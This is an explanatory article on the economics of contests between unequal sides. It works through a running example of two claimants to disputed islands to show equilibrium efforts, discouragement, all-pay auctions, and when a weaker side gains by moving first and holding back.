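# Contests between unequal sides, and when the weaker side holds back

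## What a contest between unequal sides is, and what counts as restraint

In economics, a contest is a game in which each side spends effort, which it cannot recover, to raise its chance of winning a prize or its share of the prize. Wars, lawsuits and lobbying campaigns all fit this definition. The theory began with the study of rent-seeking, which means spending money to capture a privilege such as a monopoly. Corchón's *The theory of contests* traces it to papers that Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger published between 1967 and 1980. Other economists later used the same mathematics to study arming and war.

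Much of this work concerns sides of unequal strength. The weaker side often puts in less effort than the stronger side, but in some contests it matches or exceeds the stronger side's effort. In others, it deliberately keeps its effort low because a bigger effort would provoke a bigger response. The weaker side's choice depends a good deal on what it lacks and on who moves first.

China, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brunei are at odds over the Spratly and Paracel islands in the South China Sea. In *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025) attribute the dispute partly to the natural resources that the claimants suspect are there. A simplified version has one large claimant, one small one, and a single group of islands worth the same to both. Each claimant can pay for patrol ships, garrisons or lawyers.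 Neither gets that money back, whoever ends up with the islands, and the spending doesn't make the islands more valuable.

That is already the whole model. There are two players. The prize has a value V. Side 1 chooses an effort x1 and side 2 an effort x2, each unit of effort has a cost (c1 for side 1, c2 for side 2), and the two efforts together determine side 1's chance of winning, p1. Side 1's expected payoff is then

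p1 × V − c1 × x1

and side 2's is the same with its own numbers. If the sides care only about averages and not about risk, p1 can equally well be the share of the islands that side 1 gets. Corchón's own example is a piece of land: if the claimants go to court the efforts are legal expenses, and if they go to war the efforts are the costs of raising an army.

A contest differs from ordinary production because the two sides' inputs work against each other (Skaperdas and Vaidya 2026, *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*). The audience at a sports match gets something out of the effort, but nobody does in the islands dispute, so the two claimants would be better off together if both spent less. That doesn't mean either has a reason to spend less on its own.

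### From effort to a chance of winning

The rule that turns the two efforts into chances is the contest success function, and economists mostly use one of two. In the ratio form,

p1 = x1^m / (x1^m + x2^m),

only the ratio of the efforts matters. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. Suppose side 1 puts in three times the effort of side 2. With m = 1 it wins 75% of the time, with m = 2 it wins 90% of the time, and with m = 0.5 only about 63%. A low m describes a contest in which luck does much of the work.

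In the difference form,

p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x2 − x1))),

only the gap between the efforts matters, and k measures how much a given gap counts. An effort of 10 against 0 gives the same chance as 110 against 100.

The two forms differ most when one side makes no effort. Under the ratio form, that side loses everything if the other makes any effort at all. Under the difference form, it keeps some chance of winning. With k = 0.04, for example, a side that makes no effort against an effort of 50 still wins about 12% of the time. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought the ratio form suited something like an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form a war with refuges, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. Finding and carrying off all the spoils takes a lot of effort even when nobody resists, so a side that surrenders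 may keep something.

*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) gives a more statistical way to distinguish the ratio form from the difference form. Suppose each side's performance is its effort altered by luck, and the better performance wins. With a suitable distribution of luck, this produces the difference form if luck adds to or subtracts from effort, and the ratio form if luck multiplies it. When luck multiplies effort, a side that makes no effort has a performance of zero however lucky it is.

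Neither form is clearly right. Corchón objects that under the difference form, the chances of winning depend on the units. Counting the same spending in cents instead of dollars, without adjusting k, makes the favourite's lead a hundred times larger. The ratio form doesn't depend on units, but it has the all-or-nothing jump at zero. In 2007, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of either form. The choice matters for whether a side ever disarms completely. Under the ratio form with a fixed prize, neither side chooses zero in equilibrium, while under the difference form one or both may.

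### The running example

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the contest follows the ratio form with m = 1, and a unit of effort costs the strong side 1 and the weak side 3. A unit could be a period of patrolling around the islands, which costs the small claimant three times as much. The sides choose their effort at the same time, and each knows the value of the prize and both sides' costs.

Suppose the weak side expects the strong side to put in 18.75 units of effort. If the weak side puts in 5, it wins about 21% of the time, and its expected payoff after subtracting 15 for the effort is about 6.05. If it puts in 8, it wins about 30% of the time, but subtracting 24 leaves an expected payoff of about 5.9. Its expected payoff is highest when it puts in 6.25 units, and that payoff happens to be 6.25 as well. The effort that gives a side its highest expected payoff against a given effort by the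 other side is called its best reply, so the weak side's best reply to 18.75 is 6.25.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of efforts that are best replies to each other, so that neither side gains by changing its own effort alone. To find it, set what one more unit of effort adds to each side's expected winnings equal to what the unit costs:

100 × x2 / (x1 + x2)² = 1 for the strong side,

100 × x1 / (x1 + x2)² = 3 for the weak side.

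Dividing the second equation by the first gives x1 = 3 × x2. Putting that back into the first gives 6.25 / x2 = 1, so the weak side's effort is 6.25 and the strong side's is 18.75.

| | Strong side | Weak side |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a unit of effort | 1 | 3 |
| Effort | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| Total cost | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Chance of winning | 75% | 25% |
| Expected payoff | 56.25 | 6.25 |

The strong side is the favourite, meaning its chance of winning is above one half when both sides choose at the same time. The weak side is the underdog.

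The row of total costs shows that both sides spend 18.75. Corchón proves that the two sides always spend equal amounts when the prize is worth the same to both, each has a constant unit cost, and the success function depends only on the ratio of their efforts. The small claimant therefore appears to hold back if one counts patrols, but not if one compares budgets. A claim that the weaker side "does less" is unclear unless it specifies what is being counted.

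Together, the two sides have spent 37.5 on a prize of 100. If they agreed to divide the islands 75 to 25 and spent nothing, each would be better off by 18.75. But such an agreement is not self-enforcing, because one side could break it and take all the islands from an unarmed rival with a token effort.

### What the weaker side is short of

"Weaker" can mean poorer, less effective or fewer, and these do not have the same consequences.

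The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* describe a rich nation and a poor one contesting an outside resource, with equal skill and the same cost of effort. If the prize is worth 100, each spends 25, provided the poor nation has at least that much. Wealth beyond 25 makes no difference, because neither side wants to spend more. If the poor nation has only 9, it spends all 9, the rich one spends 21, and their chances of winning are 30% and 70%. The poor nation's lower spending is hardly restraint, because it has committed everything it has.

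In the running example, a high unit cost and low effectiveness are equivalent handicaps. If a unit of effort costs both sides 1, but each unit of the strong side's effort counts three times as much in the success function, both sides choose an effort of 18.75. The chances and payoffs are exactly those in the table, because only the unit in which effort is measured has changed. In the lecture notes this multiplier stands for fighting skill, and Skaperdas and Vaidya also read it as better technology or favourable geography. Placing a lower value on the prize has a similar effect. A side that values the islands a third as much chooses the same effort as one that pays three times as much per unit, though its payoff is lower.

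A side with more members is not necessarily stronger. Garfinkel and Skaperdas begin by treating a tribe or a nation as a single actor, but if members contribute voluntarily, each would rather leave the effort to the others. Corchón shows that when each member has the same constant unit cost of effort and enjoys the victory in full, a group's total effort does not depend on its size. A thousand people then put in no more between them than ten would. Under other assumptions about costs and the prize, total effort can rise or fall as the group grows.

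Laboratory subjects also respond differently to these handicaps. *Heterogeneity, Leveling the Playing Field, and Affirmative Action in Contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2020) describes a two-player experiment in which Francesco Fallucchi and Abhijit Ramalingam chose handicaps that should each have had a similar effect on total effort. Weaker players spent more than players in an equal contest when the handicap was in ability, but less when it was in budget or the value of the prize. In *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues (2021) again found the highest total effort under unequal abilities, with disadvantaged players reacting very aggressively. When they varied the size of the ability gap, those players became volatile and tended either to give up or match their opponents. The researchers attribute this to a desire to win for its own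 sake, which the payoff formula above leaves out. Results about players with smaller budgets are therefore weak evidence about players with less ability.

### What counts as restraint

People use the word "restraint" for at least four things, and the small claimant with its few patrols could be doing any of them.

The weaker side may hold back because it is discouraged. If a unit of effort costs both sides 1, each puts in 25. If the weaker side's cost rises to 3, it puts in 6.25 because it now costs it more to win, not because it wants to influence anyone. The stronger side also cuts its effort, from 25 to 18.75, because a weaker rival takes less effort to beat. Chowdhury and colleagues call this fall in effort the discouragement effect and find the evidence for it mixed. One study they cite, by Uwe Sunde, found that in professional tennis the effect was stronger for the weaker player, but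 in some of the experiments inequality did not lower total effort.

Strategic restraint means choosing less effort than in the simultaneous game so that the other side also chooses less. In the running example, a weak side that chooses its simultaneous-game effort of 6.25 is discouraged, and only one that chooses less than that could be restraining itself strategically. It can benefit from doing so only if the other side sees the low effort and can respond. If the weak side drops to 4 and the strong side, unaware of this, stays at 18.75, the weak side's payoff falls from 6.25 to about 5.6. Restraint can help when the weak side is the leader, which visibly commits its effort first, and the strong side is the follower, which sees that effort before choosing its own. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that an underdog that can commit first chooses less effort than in the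 simultaneous game, and a favourite that can commit first chooses more. The underdog chooses less because the favourite's best reply is then to reduce its own effort. Discouragement and strategic restraint can look identical from outside. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the weak side would choose more effort if the strong side could not see it.

A side can go further and not arm at all. The outcome is submission if only the stronger side arms, and unarmed peace if neither does. Garfinkel and Syropoulos associate unarmed peace with leaving the existing division of the resource alone. A side may go without arms because it has given up or because it trusts an arrangement, so even zero effort does not show its motive.

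Finally, a side can arm and not attack. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that arms often serve as a deterrent or a bargaining tool. In the model of Garfinkel and Syropoulos, two countries first arm and then choose between war and a settlement whose terms depend on their arsenals. In the running example, suppose the two claimants have built up 18.75 and 6.25, and a battle would destroy a fifth of what the islands are worth. Fighting would bring them 60 and 20 on average, while dividing the islands in the same proportions without a fight would bring them 75 and 25, so both do better by not fighting. This outcome is called armed peace, and the claimants still don't recover the 37.5 they spent on arms.

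## How each side answers the other's effort

The two claimants in the running example settle at 18.75 and 6.25 units of effort because each effort is the best reply to the other. Their replies to any other effort come from the same equations. The strong side's was

100 × x2 / (x1 + x2)² = 1.

Rearranging and taking the square root gives x1 + x2 = √(100 × x2), so the strong side's best reply is

x1 = √(100 × x2) − x2.

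The same steps with a unit cost of 3 give the weak side's best reply:

x2 = √(100 × x1 / 3) − x1.

Where a formula gives a negative number, the best reply is zero.

| Effort of the other side | Strong side's best reply | Weak side's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.8 |
| 6.25 | 18.75 | 8.2 |
| 8.3 | 20.5 | 8.3 |
| 18.75 | 24.6 | 6.25 |
| 25 | 25 | 3.9 |
| 33.3 | 24.4 | 0 |

As the other side's effort grows, each side's best reply rises and then falls. The reply peaks when it equals the other side's effort, which makes the odds even. The peak is 25 for the strong side and 8.3 for the weak side. The weak side stays out once the strong side's effort reaches 33.3, because even its first unit of effort would add no more to its expected winnings than the 3 it costs.

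In equilibrium, the strong side's reply curve is rising and the weak side's is falling. The slope of the strong side's reply is 5/√x2 − 1, which is +1 when x2 is 6.25. The weak side's slope is −1/3. If the weak side increased its effort slightly, the strong side would want to add the same amount. If the strong side increased its effort slightly, the weak side would want to cut its own by a third of that amount.

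### Why the favourite follows and the underdog yields

When the weak side makes almost no effort, the strong side has nearly won already, so extra effort gains it little. When the weak side raises its effort, the result becomes less certain and the strong side's extra effort counts for more. If the strong side's effort is 18.75 and the weak side's is 6.25, one more unit from the strong side adds 1 to its expected winnings, which just covers the cost. If the weak side went up to 8, that unit would add about 1.12, so the strong side would do better to raise its effort as well.

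The weaker side is already behind, and when the stronger side increases its effort, each unit of the weaker side's effort becomes a smaller share of the total. In equilibrium, the weaker side's next unit adds 3 and costs 3. If the stronger side raised its effort to 22, that unit would add only about 2.76 and still cost 3, so the weaker side would cut back.

Efforts are strategic complements for a side if its own extra effort becomes more worthwhile when the other side tries harder, and strategic substitutes if it becomes less worthwhile. The terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a study by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer of firms that compete in several markets. In the running example, efforts are complements for the strong side and substitutes for the weak one. Kirkegaard (2024) points out in *Log-Supermodular Contests* that a two-sided contest always has this split, except where the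 effect is zero. The split arises because the two sides' chances of winning add up to one.

*Having the cards* (Tsuchiya 2025) finds the same split in a model of a war where an outside power helps one combatant after seeing how hard both are fighting. The combatant with the ally fights harder when its enemy does, to defend its share. The enemy fights less when the combatant with the ally fights more, to avoid using effort inefficiently.

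### How general the pattern is

The split alone doesn't determine which side follows and which yields. Dixit showed that the favourite follows and the underdog yields for two families of success function, one based on the ratio of the two sides' efforts and the other on the difference between them. Kirkegaard assumes no particular formula and lets effort and luck together determine each side's performance. In this model, the favourite follows and the underdog yields whenever luck works in the same way for both sides, meaning that either could exactly match the other's prospects by making enough effort, even if one would find this harder.

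The proof also needs a condition on how effort and luck combine. Roughly, the higher the standard a side has to reach, the more extra effort must favour a side already working hard over one hardly working. Kirkegaard cites Hector Chade and Jeroen Swinkels, who found that this held for every probability distribution they knew to be commonly used in economics. Exceptions can be constructed, including one in which the favourite yields and the underdog follows. In a borderline case, effort only raises the chance that a side's performance comes from the better of two fixed distributions, and each side's best effort doesn't depend on what the other does.

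The pattern is much less reliable when luck affects the two sides differently. In one of Kirkegaard's examples, two product developers compete, and one thinks more unconventionally and so gets more variable results. Each side's reply still has at most one peak, but the peak need not come at even odds, so a favourite may cut its effort when the underdog does more. The usual pattern still holds if the two have the same costs and one of them is more productive, responds more to extra effort, and values the prize at least as highly as the other.

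Chance probably affects two fleets in much the same way when they patrol the same waters in similar ships. It affects a fleet differently from a claimant that relies on a court ruling, so knowing which side is the favourite would not be enough to predict who gives way in that dispute.

### Discouragement

When the weak side's unit cost rises from 1 to 3, its best reply to an effort of 25 drops from 25 to 3.9. The strong side's best reply to 3.9 is 15.8, the weak side's reply to that is 7.1, and the strong side's reply to 7.1 is 19.6. The swings keep shrinking until the efforts settle at 18.75 for the strong side and 6.25 for the weak side. Claimants who choose at the same time don't go through these steps, but the sequence shows how one side's handicap lowers the effort of both.

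If a unit of effort costs the strong side 1 and the weak side c, the strong side puts in 100c/(1 + c)² and the weak side puts in 100/(1 + c)². Their total effort is 100/(1 + c), which is 50 when their costs are equal (c = 1) and 25 when the weak side's cost is three times as high (c = 3).

Both sides spend less when the odds are uneven. According to a formula in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026), each side in a single battle with m no greater than 1 spends m × p1 × p2 × V, where p1 and p2 are the two sides' chances of winning. The product of these chances is largest when both are one half. If m × V is 100, each side spends 25 at even odds and 18.75 at 75 to 25.

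The effect on effort also depends on which side changes. With costs of 1 and 3, total effort is 25. If the weak side's cost rises to 4, the strong side's effort falls to 16 and the weak side's to 4, for a total of 20. If the strong side's cost falls to 0.75 instead, the cost ratio is also four to one, but the efforts are 21.3 and 5.3, for a total of 26.7. Kirkegaard finds that each side's effort moves in the same direction beyond this example when luck works alike for both. Both sides do less when the weak side gets weaker, but when the strong side gets stronger, it does more and the weak side does less.

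This is a problem for the common claim that inequality lowers total effort. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that the claim has no robust basis in theory, because the answer often depends on how one makes the sides unequal. In the running example, total effort is 100 divided by the sum of the two unit costs, so two equal claimants who each paid 2 per unit would put in 25 between them, the same as the unequal pair. On that comparison, the drop from 50 to 25 comes entirely from higher costs, not from inequality. Inequality does lower total spending, since two equal claimants would spend 50 whatever their common cost, while the unequal ones spend 37.5.

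Drugov and Ryvkin know of only one widely used model, along with its mathematical equivalents, in which both sides reduce their effort as inequality grows, as in the usual account. That model is the ratio form in which ability multiplies effort. They also describe a tournament in which total effort rises with inequality.

Laboratory evidence that inequality reduces effort is stronger for the underdog than for the favourite. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, had 192 subjects compete in pairs under the ratio form with m = 1. In some sessions the two players were equal, and in others one received twice as many lottery tickets for each point invested. With a prize of 1,000 points, the model predicts that equal players invest 250 each and unequal players about 222 each. In the later rounds, equal players invested 260 on average, weak players 191 and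 strong players 259. Weak players therefore cut back more than the model predicts, and strong players hardly at all.

The best reply to a steady 191 would have been about 214, so the strong players spent too much if they cared only about points. March and Sahm suggest that favourites feel they deserve to win and would be especially disappointed to lose. They also cite an experiment by Bettina Rockenbach and Marcin Waligora in which strong players did spend less once the cost ratio reached four to one. In an elimination contest, where winners go on to a further round, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer found that cost differences raised spending when they should have lowered it. If real favourites are this slow to cut their spending, the slope of +1 overstates what an underdog can gain by doing less.

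### When the higher effort always wins

If the decisiveness m grows without limit, the side with the higher effort always wins, however small its lead. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the loser pays too. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) sets out its equilibria and credits the result for unequal sides to Arye Hillman and John Riley. As in the ratio form, the weak side's threefold cost has the same effect as cutting its prize to a third, here 33.3.

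No pair of fixed efforts can be an equilibrium here, so each side has to be unpredictable. If the weak side put in 10, the strong side would put in slightly more, and the weak side would then want either to exceed that or to save its effort. An effort above 33.3 would leave the weak side worse off even if it won, so it would drop to zero. But if it were certain to put in zero, the strong side would need almost no effort to win, and the weak side could then take the islands with a small effort.

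In equilibrium, the strong side picks an effort at random between 0 and 33.3, with every level equally likely. The weak side stays out two times in three, and otherwise picks at random from the same range. Neither can do better:

- If the weak side puts in x, it wins with probability x/33.3. That is worth 3x on average, and the effort costs 3x, so it gains nothing on average whether it fights or stays out.
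- If the strong side puts in x, it wins with probability (66.7 + x)/100. After it pays x for the effort, it is left with 66.7 on average, whichever x it picks.

When the weak side takes part, it wins half the time, so overall it wins one time in six. The average efforts below follow from formulas in *On asymmetry in all-pay auctions* (Yoon, 2017).

| | Ratio form, m = 1 | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
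| Strong side's average effort | 18.75 | 16.7 |
| Weak side's average effort | 6.25 | 5.6 |
| Weak side's chance of winning | 25% | 16.7% |
| Strong side's expected payoff | 56.25 | 66.7 |
| Weak side's expected payoff | 6.25 | 0 |
| Total effort if both paid 1 per unit | 50 | 100 |

Discouragement is far stronger here than in the ratio form. Raising one side's cost from 1 to 3 cuts total effort from 100 to about 22. The direction of the effect is also less ambiguous. Yoon observes that total effort falls whether the weak side values the prize less or the strong side values it more. Lowering the strong side's cost to 0.75, which raised total effort in the ratio form, would reduce it here to about 21.

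Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022), in *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, tested the all-pay auction with this three-to-one gap at the University of Bonn. The prize was worth 180 to one player and 60 to the other. In equilibrium, the strong player should bid 30 on average and the weak player 10, with the weak player bidding zero two-thirds of the time. Weak players did bid less than strong ones, but strong players also bid zero many times, which they should almost never do.

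The researchers also tried rules that helped the weak player, such as a cap on bids and a tie-break in its favour. Weak players then bid more on average. Strong players bid less aggressively, even where the equilibrium didn't predict it, so total bids changed much less than expected. Weak players can also take part more often than they should. The weakest players tended to do so in *All-pay contests with unordered cost asymmetry* (2025), a laboratory study of contests where they had a cost advantage at low bids.

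### Whether giving up is restraint

A small claimant that keeps its boats in harbour two times out of three does so because fighting would gain it nothing on average. This isn't strategic restraint, because the strong side chooses its effort without knowing whether the boats have sailed.

Because the strong side expects the weak side to stay out some of the time, it puts in 16.7 on average instead of the 50 it would put in against an equal. The weak side gains nothing from this. Its expected payoff is zero, as it would be between equals, while the strong side's rises from zero to 66.7. The weak side is indifferent between staying out and fighting, since both give it an expected payoff of zero. But if it stayed out less often, the strong side would no longer be willing to choose low efforts, and the equilibrium would break down.

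The Bonn experiment partly fits this reading. Weak players bid more once the rules improved their chances, as expected if poor odds had been discouraging them. But some strong players also bid zero, and poor odds can't have been their reason. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues find that their data fit a theory in which people think only a limited number of steps ahead. A zero bid therefore doesn't prove either discouragement or restraint.

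In the ratio form with m = 1, the weak side puts in less effort but still competes at a cost ratio of three to one, or at any other finite ratio. If it moved first, it could gain by putting in even less, because the strong side's reply slopes upward.

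## When the weaker side moves first and spends less

Suppose the small claimant settles its number of patrols in public, and the large claimant sees the number before choosing its own. The weak side can now work out how the strong side will answer. If the weak side puts in x2, the strong side's best reply brings their combined effort to √(100 × x2), so the weak side's expected payoff is

10√x2 − 3 × x2.

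When the weaker side's effort is x2, one more unit adds 5/√x2 to its expected winnings and costs 3. Its best choice is where the two are equal, at √x2 = 5/3, which means an effort of 2.78. The stronger side then responds with an effort of 13.89.

If the strong side goes first, extra effort raises its chance of winning against any given effort by the weak side, and also leads the weak side to put in less. The strong side therefore gains by raising its effort until it reaches 33.3, where the weak side gives up and the strong side is certain to win.

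| | Both at once | Weak side first | Strong side first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong side's effort | 18.75 | 13.89 | 33.3 |
| Weak side's effort | 6.25 | 2.78 | 0 |
| Weak side's chance of winning | 25% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Strong side's expected payoff | 56.25 | 69.4 | 66.7 |
| Weak side's expected payoff | 6.25 | 8.3 | 0 |
| Total spending | 37.5 | 22.2 | 33.3 |

In both orders, the leader's effort moves away from the simultaneous game in the direction that Dixit found in 1987.

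### What the weak side gains by leading

If the weak side cuts its effort slightly from 6.25 units, its payoff barely falls even if the strong side doesn't react. If the strong side sees a cut to 5.25, it lowers its own effort to 17.7, and the weak side's payoff rises to about 7.2. The weak side keeps cutting until a further cut would reduce its winnings by more than the effort it saves.

When the weaker side cuts back to 2.78, its chance of winning falls from one in four to one in six. This lowers its expected winnings by 8.3 but its spending by 10.4, so it is about 2.1 better off. Economists call this gain from moving first, compared with moving at the same time, the value of commitment.

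The strong side gains much more from the arrangement than the weak side does. It wins more often and spends less, so its payoff rises by 13.2. The weak side gets about a seventh of the 15.3 that the two sides save between them.

If the prize is 100 and a unit of effort costs the weak side c and the strong side 1, the weak side can expect a payoff of 25/c when it moves first and 100/(1 + c)² when both sides move at once. Moving first raises its payoff from 16 to 16.7 when c is 1.5, and about triples it, from 0.8 to 2.5, when c is 10. The gain never exceeds about 2.3, so this restraint helps the weak side but doesn't make up for its disadvantage.

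Equal sides gain nothing from moving first. Each side's effort in reply is highest when the two efforts match, so a small change by the leader leaves the follower's effort almost unchanged. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) credits Bruce Linster with showing in 1993 that the order of moves does not affect efforts between equal sides. In *Commitment in symmetric contests*, Possajennikov (2009) proved for a wide class of ratio contests that no commitment of any size can raise an equal side's payoff.

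With three or more sides, however, Dixit found that any one side will overcommit if none of its rivals is more likely than not to win. Under that condition, even a very small claimant would do best to put in extra effort when it moves first. The Spratly Islands have more than two claimants, so restraint by the smaller ones makes sense as a strategy mainly if one rival dominates the rest.

The weak side benefits from moving first only if luck also plays a fair part in the result. In an all-pay auction, where the greater effort always wins, the strong side would exceed any effort worth making for the weak side. A weak side that moved first would therefore make no effort, and the strong side would take the islands with a token effort. The weak side's expected payoff would be zero, the same as when both sides move at once, and only the strong side would gain from the order of moves.

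### Who chooses to go first

*The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) describes how economists used to justify the simultaneous model. They argued that each side prefers moving first to moving at the same time, so both will rush to move as early as possible and end up moving together.

Baik and Shogren (1992), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests: Comment*, and Wolfgang Leininger (1993) independently questioned this. They added a stage before the contest in which each side decides whether to act early or late. If both choose the same time, they play the simultaneous game; otherwise, the late side sees what the early side has done.

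In the running example, the choice looks like this, with the weak side's payoff first in each cell:

| | Strong side early | Strong side late |
|---|---|---|
| Weak side early | 6.25, 56.25 | 8.3, 69.4 |
| Weak side late | 0, 66.7 | 6.25, 56.25 |

The weak side does better by going early whatever the strong side does. Knowing this, the strong side waits, because its payoff is 69.4 if it waits and 56.25 if it also goes early. Both sides get their highest payoff from this order, so they don't race to go first.

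*More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994), a comment on Leininger's article, describes two sides who agree that the weaker should move first, whether it is weaker because it values the prize less or because its effort is less effective. Together they spend less than they would if they moved at the same time.

Baik and Shogren also argued that the social cost of the contest rises when the favourite leads and falls when the underdog leads. In the running example, total effort falls from 25 units to 16.7 when the underdog leads, and total spending falls from 37.5 to 22.2. When the favourite leads, total effort rises to 33.3 units, but total spending falls to 33.3 because the weak side stops its expensive patrols altogether. In this model, a leading favourite reduces total spending whenever the cost ratio is above about 2.4. Below that, a leading favourite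 increases both effort and spending.

All this assumes that the leader's effort is visible and final, that each side acts only once, and that both know how strong the other is. It also assumes that fighting does no damage to the islands and that neither side cares how the other fares.

### Low effort is hard to make final

Once the strong side has chosen to spend 13.89, the weak side would gain by spending more than it did. Its best reply is 7.6, which would raise its expected payoff from 8.3 to 12.6. A strong side that expects this will spend more than 13.89.

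Suppose both sides can add to their efforts in a second round. The weak side starts that round with 2.78 and the strong side with nothing. Both are below what they would choose in the simultaneous game, so they add effort until the weak side reaches 6.25 and the strong side reaches 18.75. The weak side's early restraint therefore has no effect.

The strong side doesn't have this difficulty. If it has already put 33.3 into patrols, it can't get that effort back, and the weak side does best to stay at home. Because effort is easier to add than to take back, a side can commit to a lot of it more easily than to a little. A small claimant that wants the benefits of moving first has to make later increases impossible or very expensive, perhaps by closing a shipyard. Promising to keep its fleet small would not be enough, since it would gain by breaking the promise.

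### Looking has to cost nothing

Morgan and Várdy changed one assumption, so that the follower can see the leader's effort only by paying for it. They found that any such cost, however small, eliminates the value of commitment.

In the running example, suppose the strong side has to pay a small fee to count the weak side's patrols. If it is sure that the weak side has sent 2.78, it can reply with 13.89 without counting. But if the strong side isn't going to count, the weak side would do better to send 7.6, and the strong side can work this out too. The only efforts that neither side would gain by changing are 18.75 for the strong side and 6.25 for the weak side, the same as if they had moved at the same time.

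If the weak side chose its effort at random, the strong side would have something to learn, which could make it worth paying to observe that effort. Morgan and Várdy show that the weak side can't credibly do this. Whatever it expects the strong side to do, a single level of effort gives it the highest payoff, so it would always be tempted to choose that level. The result also holds when the sides choose their timing, even if each can see for free whether the other has acted and pays only to learn how much effort it made.

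The value of commitment depends greatly on whether the follower sees effort or results. Morgan and Várdy contrast lobbying with the long jump. A pressure group can find out that its rival has hired an expensive lobbying firm, but not how well the lobbying is working until the legislature votes. A long jumper sees how far a rival jumped but not how hard the rival tried. Because distance depends partly on luck, looking is worthwhile even for someone who knows exactly how hard the rival always tries. When the follower can see results, and looking is easy enough, commitment keeps its full value. A large claimant might therefore respond to restraint it can see in the state of the islands, such as which reefs the other side holds, but not to a budget it would have to investigate.

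How damaging this is depends on how literally one takes the model, which needs a follower so certain about the leader's plans that it has no use for evidence. Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* lets the follower choose how accurate a report to buy, instead of offering only perfect knowledge or none. In one equilibrium, the leader acts unpredictably, the follower pays for information, and the leader does even better than in the standard game. But Pelosse's main result is about a favourite that leads, so it lends less support to restraint by an underdog.

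### Not knowing how strong the other side is

A follower sees the leader's effort, so it can respond without knowing how strong the leader is. The leader has to predict that response, which depends on the follower's strength.

Suppose the weak side still has a unit cost of 3, but thinks the other side's cost is equally likely to be 1 or 3. It would want to lead with 2.78 if it knew the rival's cost was 1, and with 8.33, the same as in the simultaneous game, if it knew the cost was 3. Since it doesn't know, its best choice is about 5.2. If the rival turns out to be strong, the weak side has put in only about a unit less than it would have in the simultaneous game, and its expected payoff is 7.2 rather than the 8.3 it would get by leading with 2.78.

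Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista, in *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, analyse contests in which the sides value the prize differently and each knows only its own value. The side that moves first considers how each type of rival it might face would respond. It still has a reason to hold back, but doing so becomes a bet that the rival is strong.

### When fighting damages the prize

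War destroys things and takes soldiers away from other work, so *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models* (Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi, 2010) lets the prize shrink as the two sides put in more effort. Each side still chooses whether to act early or late, but the underdog no longer has to move first.

What happens depends on how each side responds to the other's effort in the simultaneous game:

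- If one side would raise its effort in response to the other's and the other would lower its own, the side that would lower its own leads.
- If both would lower their efforts, both choose to go early and they move at the same time.
- If both would raise their efforts, either side may lead.

With a fixed prize, the side that lowers its effort is always the underdog. This need not be true when effort damages the prize. In one of Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi's examples, a unit of side 1's effort counts for twice as much in the contest as a unit of side 2's, but also does far more damage to the prize. Side 1 therefore fights cautiously and wins only about 42% of the time, which makes side 2 the favourite. Side 1 would still raise its effort if side 2 did, so side 2 moves first and lowers its effort.

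Another example has two sides with 10 units of resources each, which they can use for joint production or for arms. Arming takes twice as much out of production for side 1, which arms less and wins 39% of the time. When both move at once, side 1 can expect 1.95 and side 2 3.08. If side 1 moves first, they can expect 2.00 and 3.81, and if side 2 moves first, 2.40 and 3.13. Both do better in either order than when they move at once, but each would rather the other moved first.

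This happens because when one side arms, the two can produce less, so the other gives up less by arming too. As a result, both sides' efforts rise and fall together. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi choose between the two orders using a standard rule that favours the outcome the sides would lose more by departing from, and in this example the weaker side leads under that rule. This conclusion is much less secure than Baik and Shogren's, where the weak side has a reason to go early whatever the other does.

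As in the earlier result, whenever the sides choose to move in turn, the leader puts in less than it would if both moved at once, but here the leader need not be the weaker side. Even equal sides can gain from this kind of restraint when fighting reduces the prize.

### When the sides mind being unequal

People in contests may also care how they do compared with their rivals. *Distributional Preferences in Probabilistic and Share Contests* (Hoffmann and Kolmar, 2013) models contests in which each side dislikes a gap between its expected share of the prize and the other's. This dislike may be stronger or weaker when a side is behind than when it is ahead.

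If the underdog strongly dislikes being ahead, a favourite that moves first can put in less effort than in the simultaneous game, the opposite of what Dixit found. The favourite can hold back because it knows that the underdog won't take advantage of its lower effort. Hoffmann and Kolmar point out that this can reverse the advice that the underdog should move first.

Probably few people meet the condition. Hoffmann and Kolmar cite research by Charles Bellemare, Sabine Kröger and Arthur van Soest, who found that young, well-educated people care almost exclusively about being behind. Most subjects in contest experiments are students, so the effect is probably uncommon in the laboratory.

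### What happens in the laboratory

Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, ran an early experiment on the order of moves. Favourites who moved first put in more effort than in the Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and underdogs often chose the best reply to what they saw. The players used up significantly more of the prize than in that equilibrium. This supports Dixit's prediction about favourites and Baik and Shogren's point about the waste they cause. The experiment provides little evidence on whether underdogs hold back when they move first.

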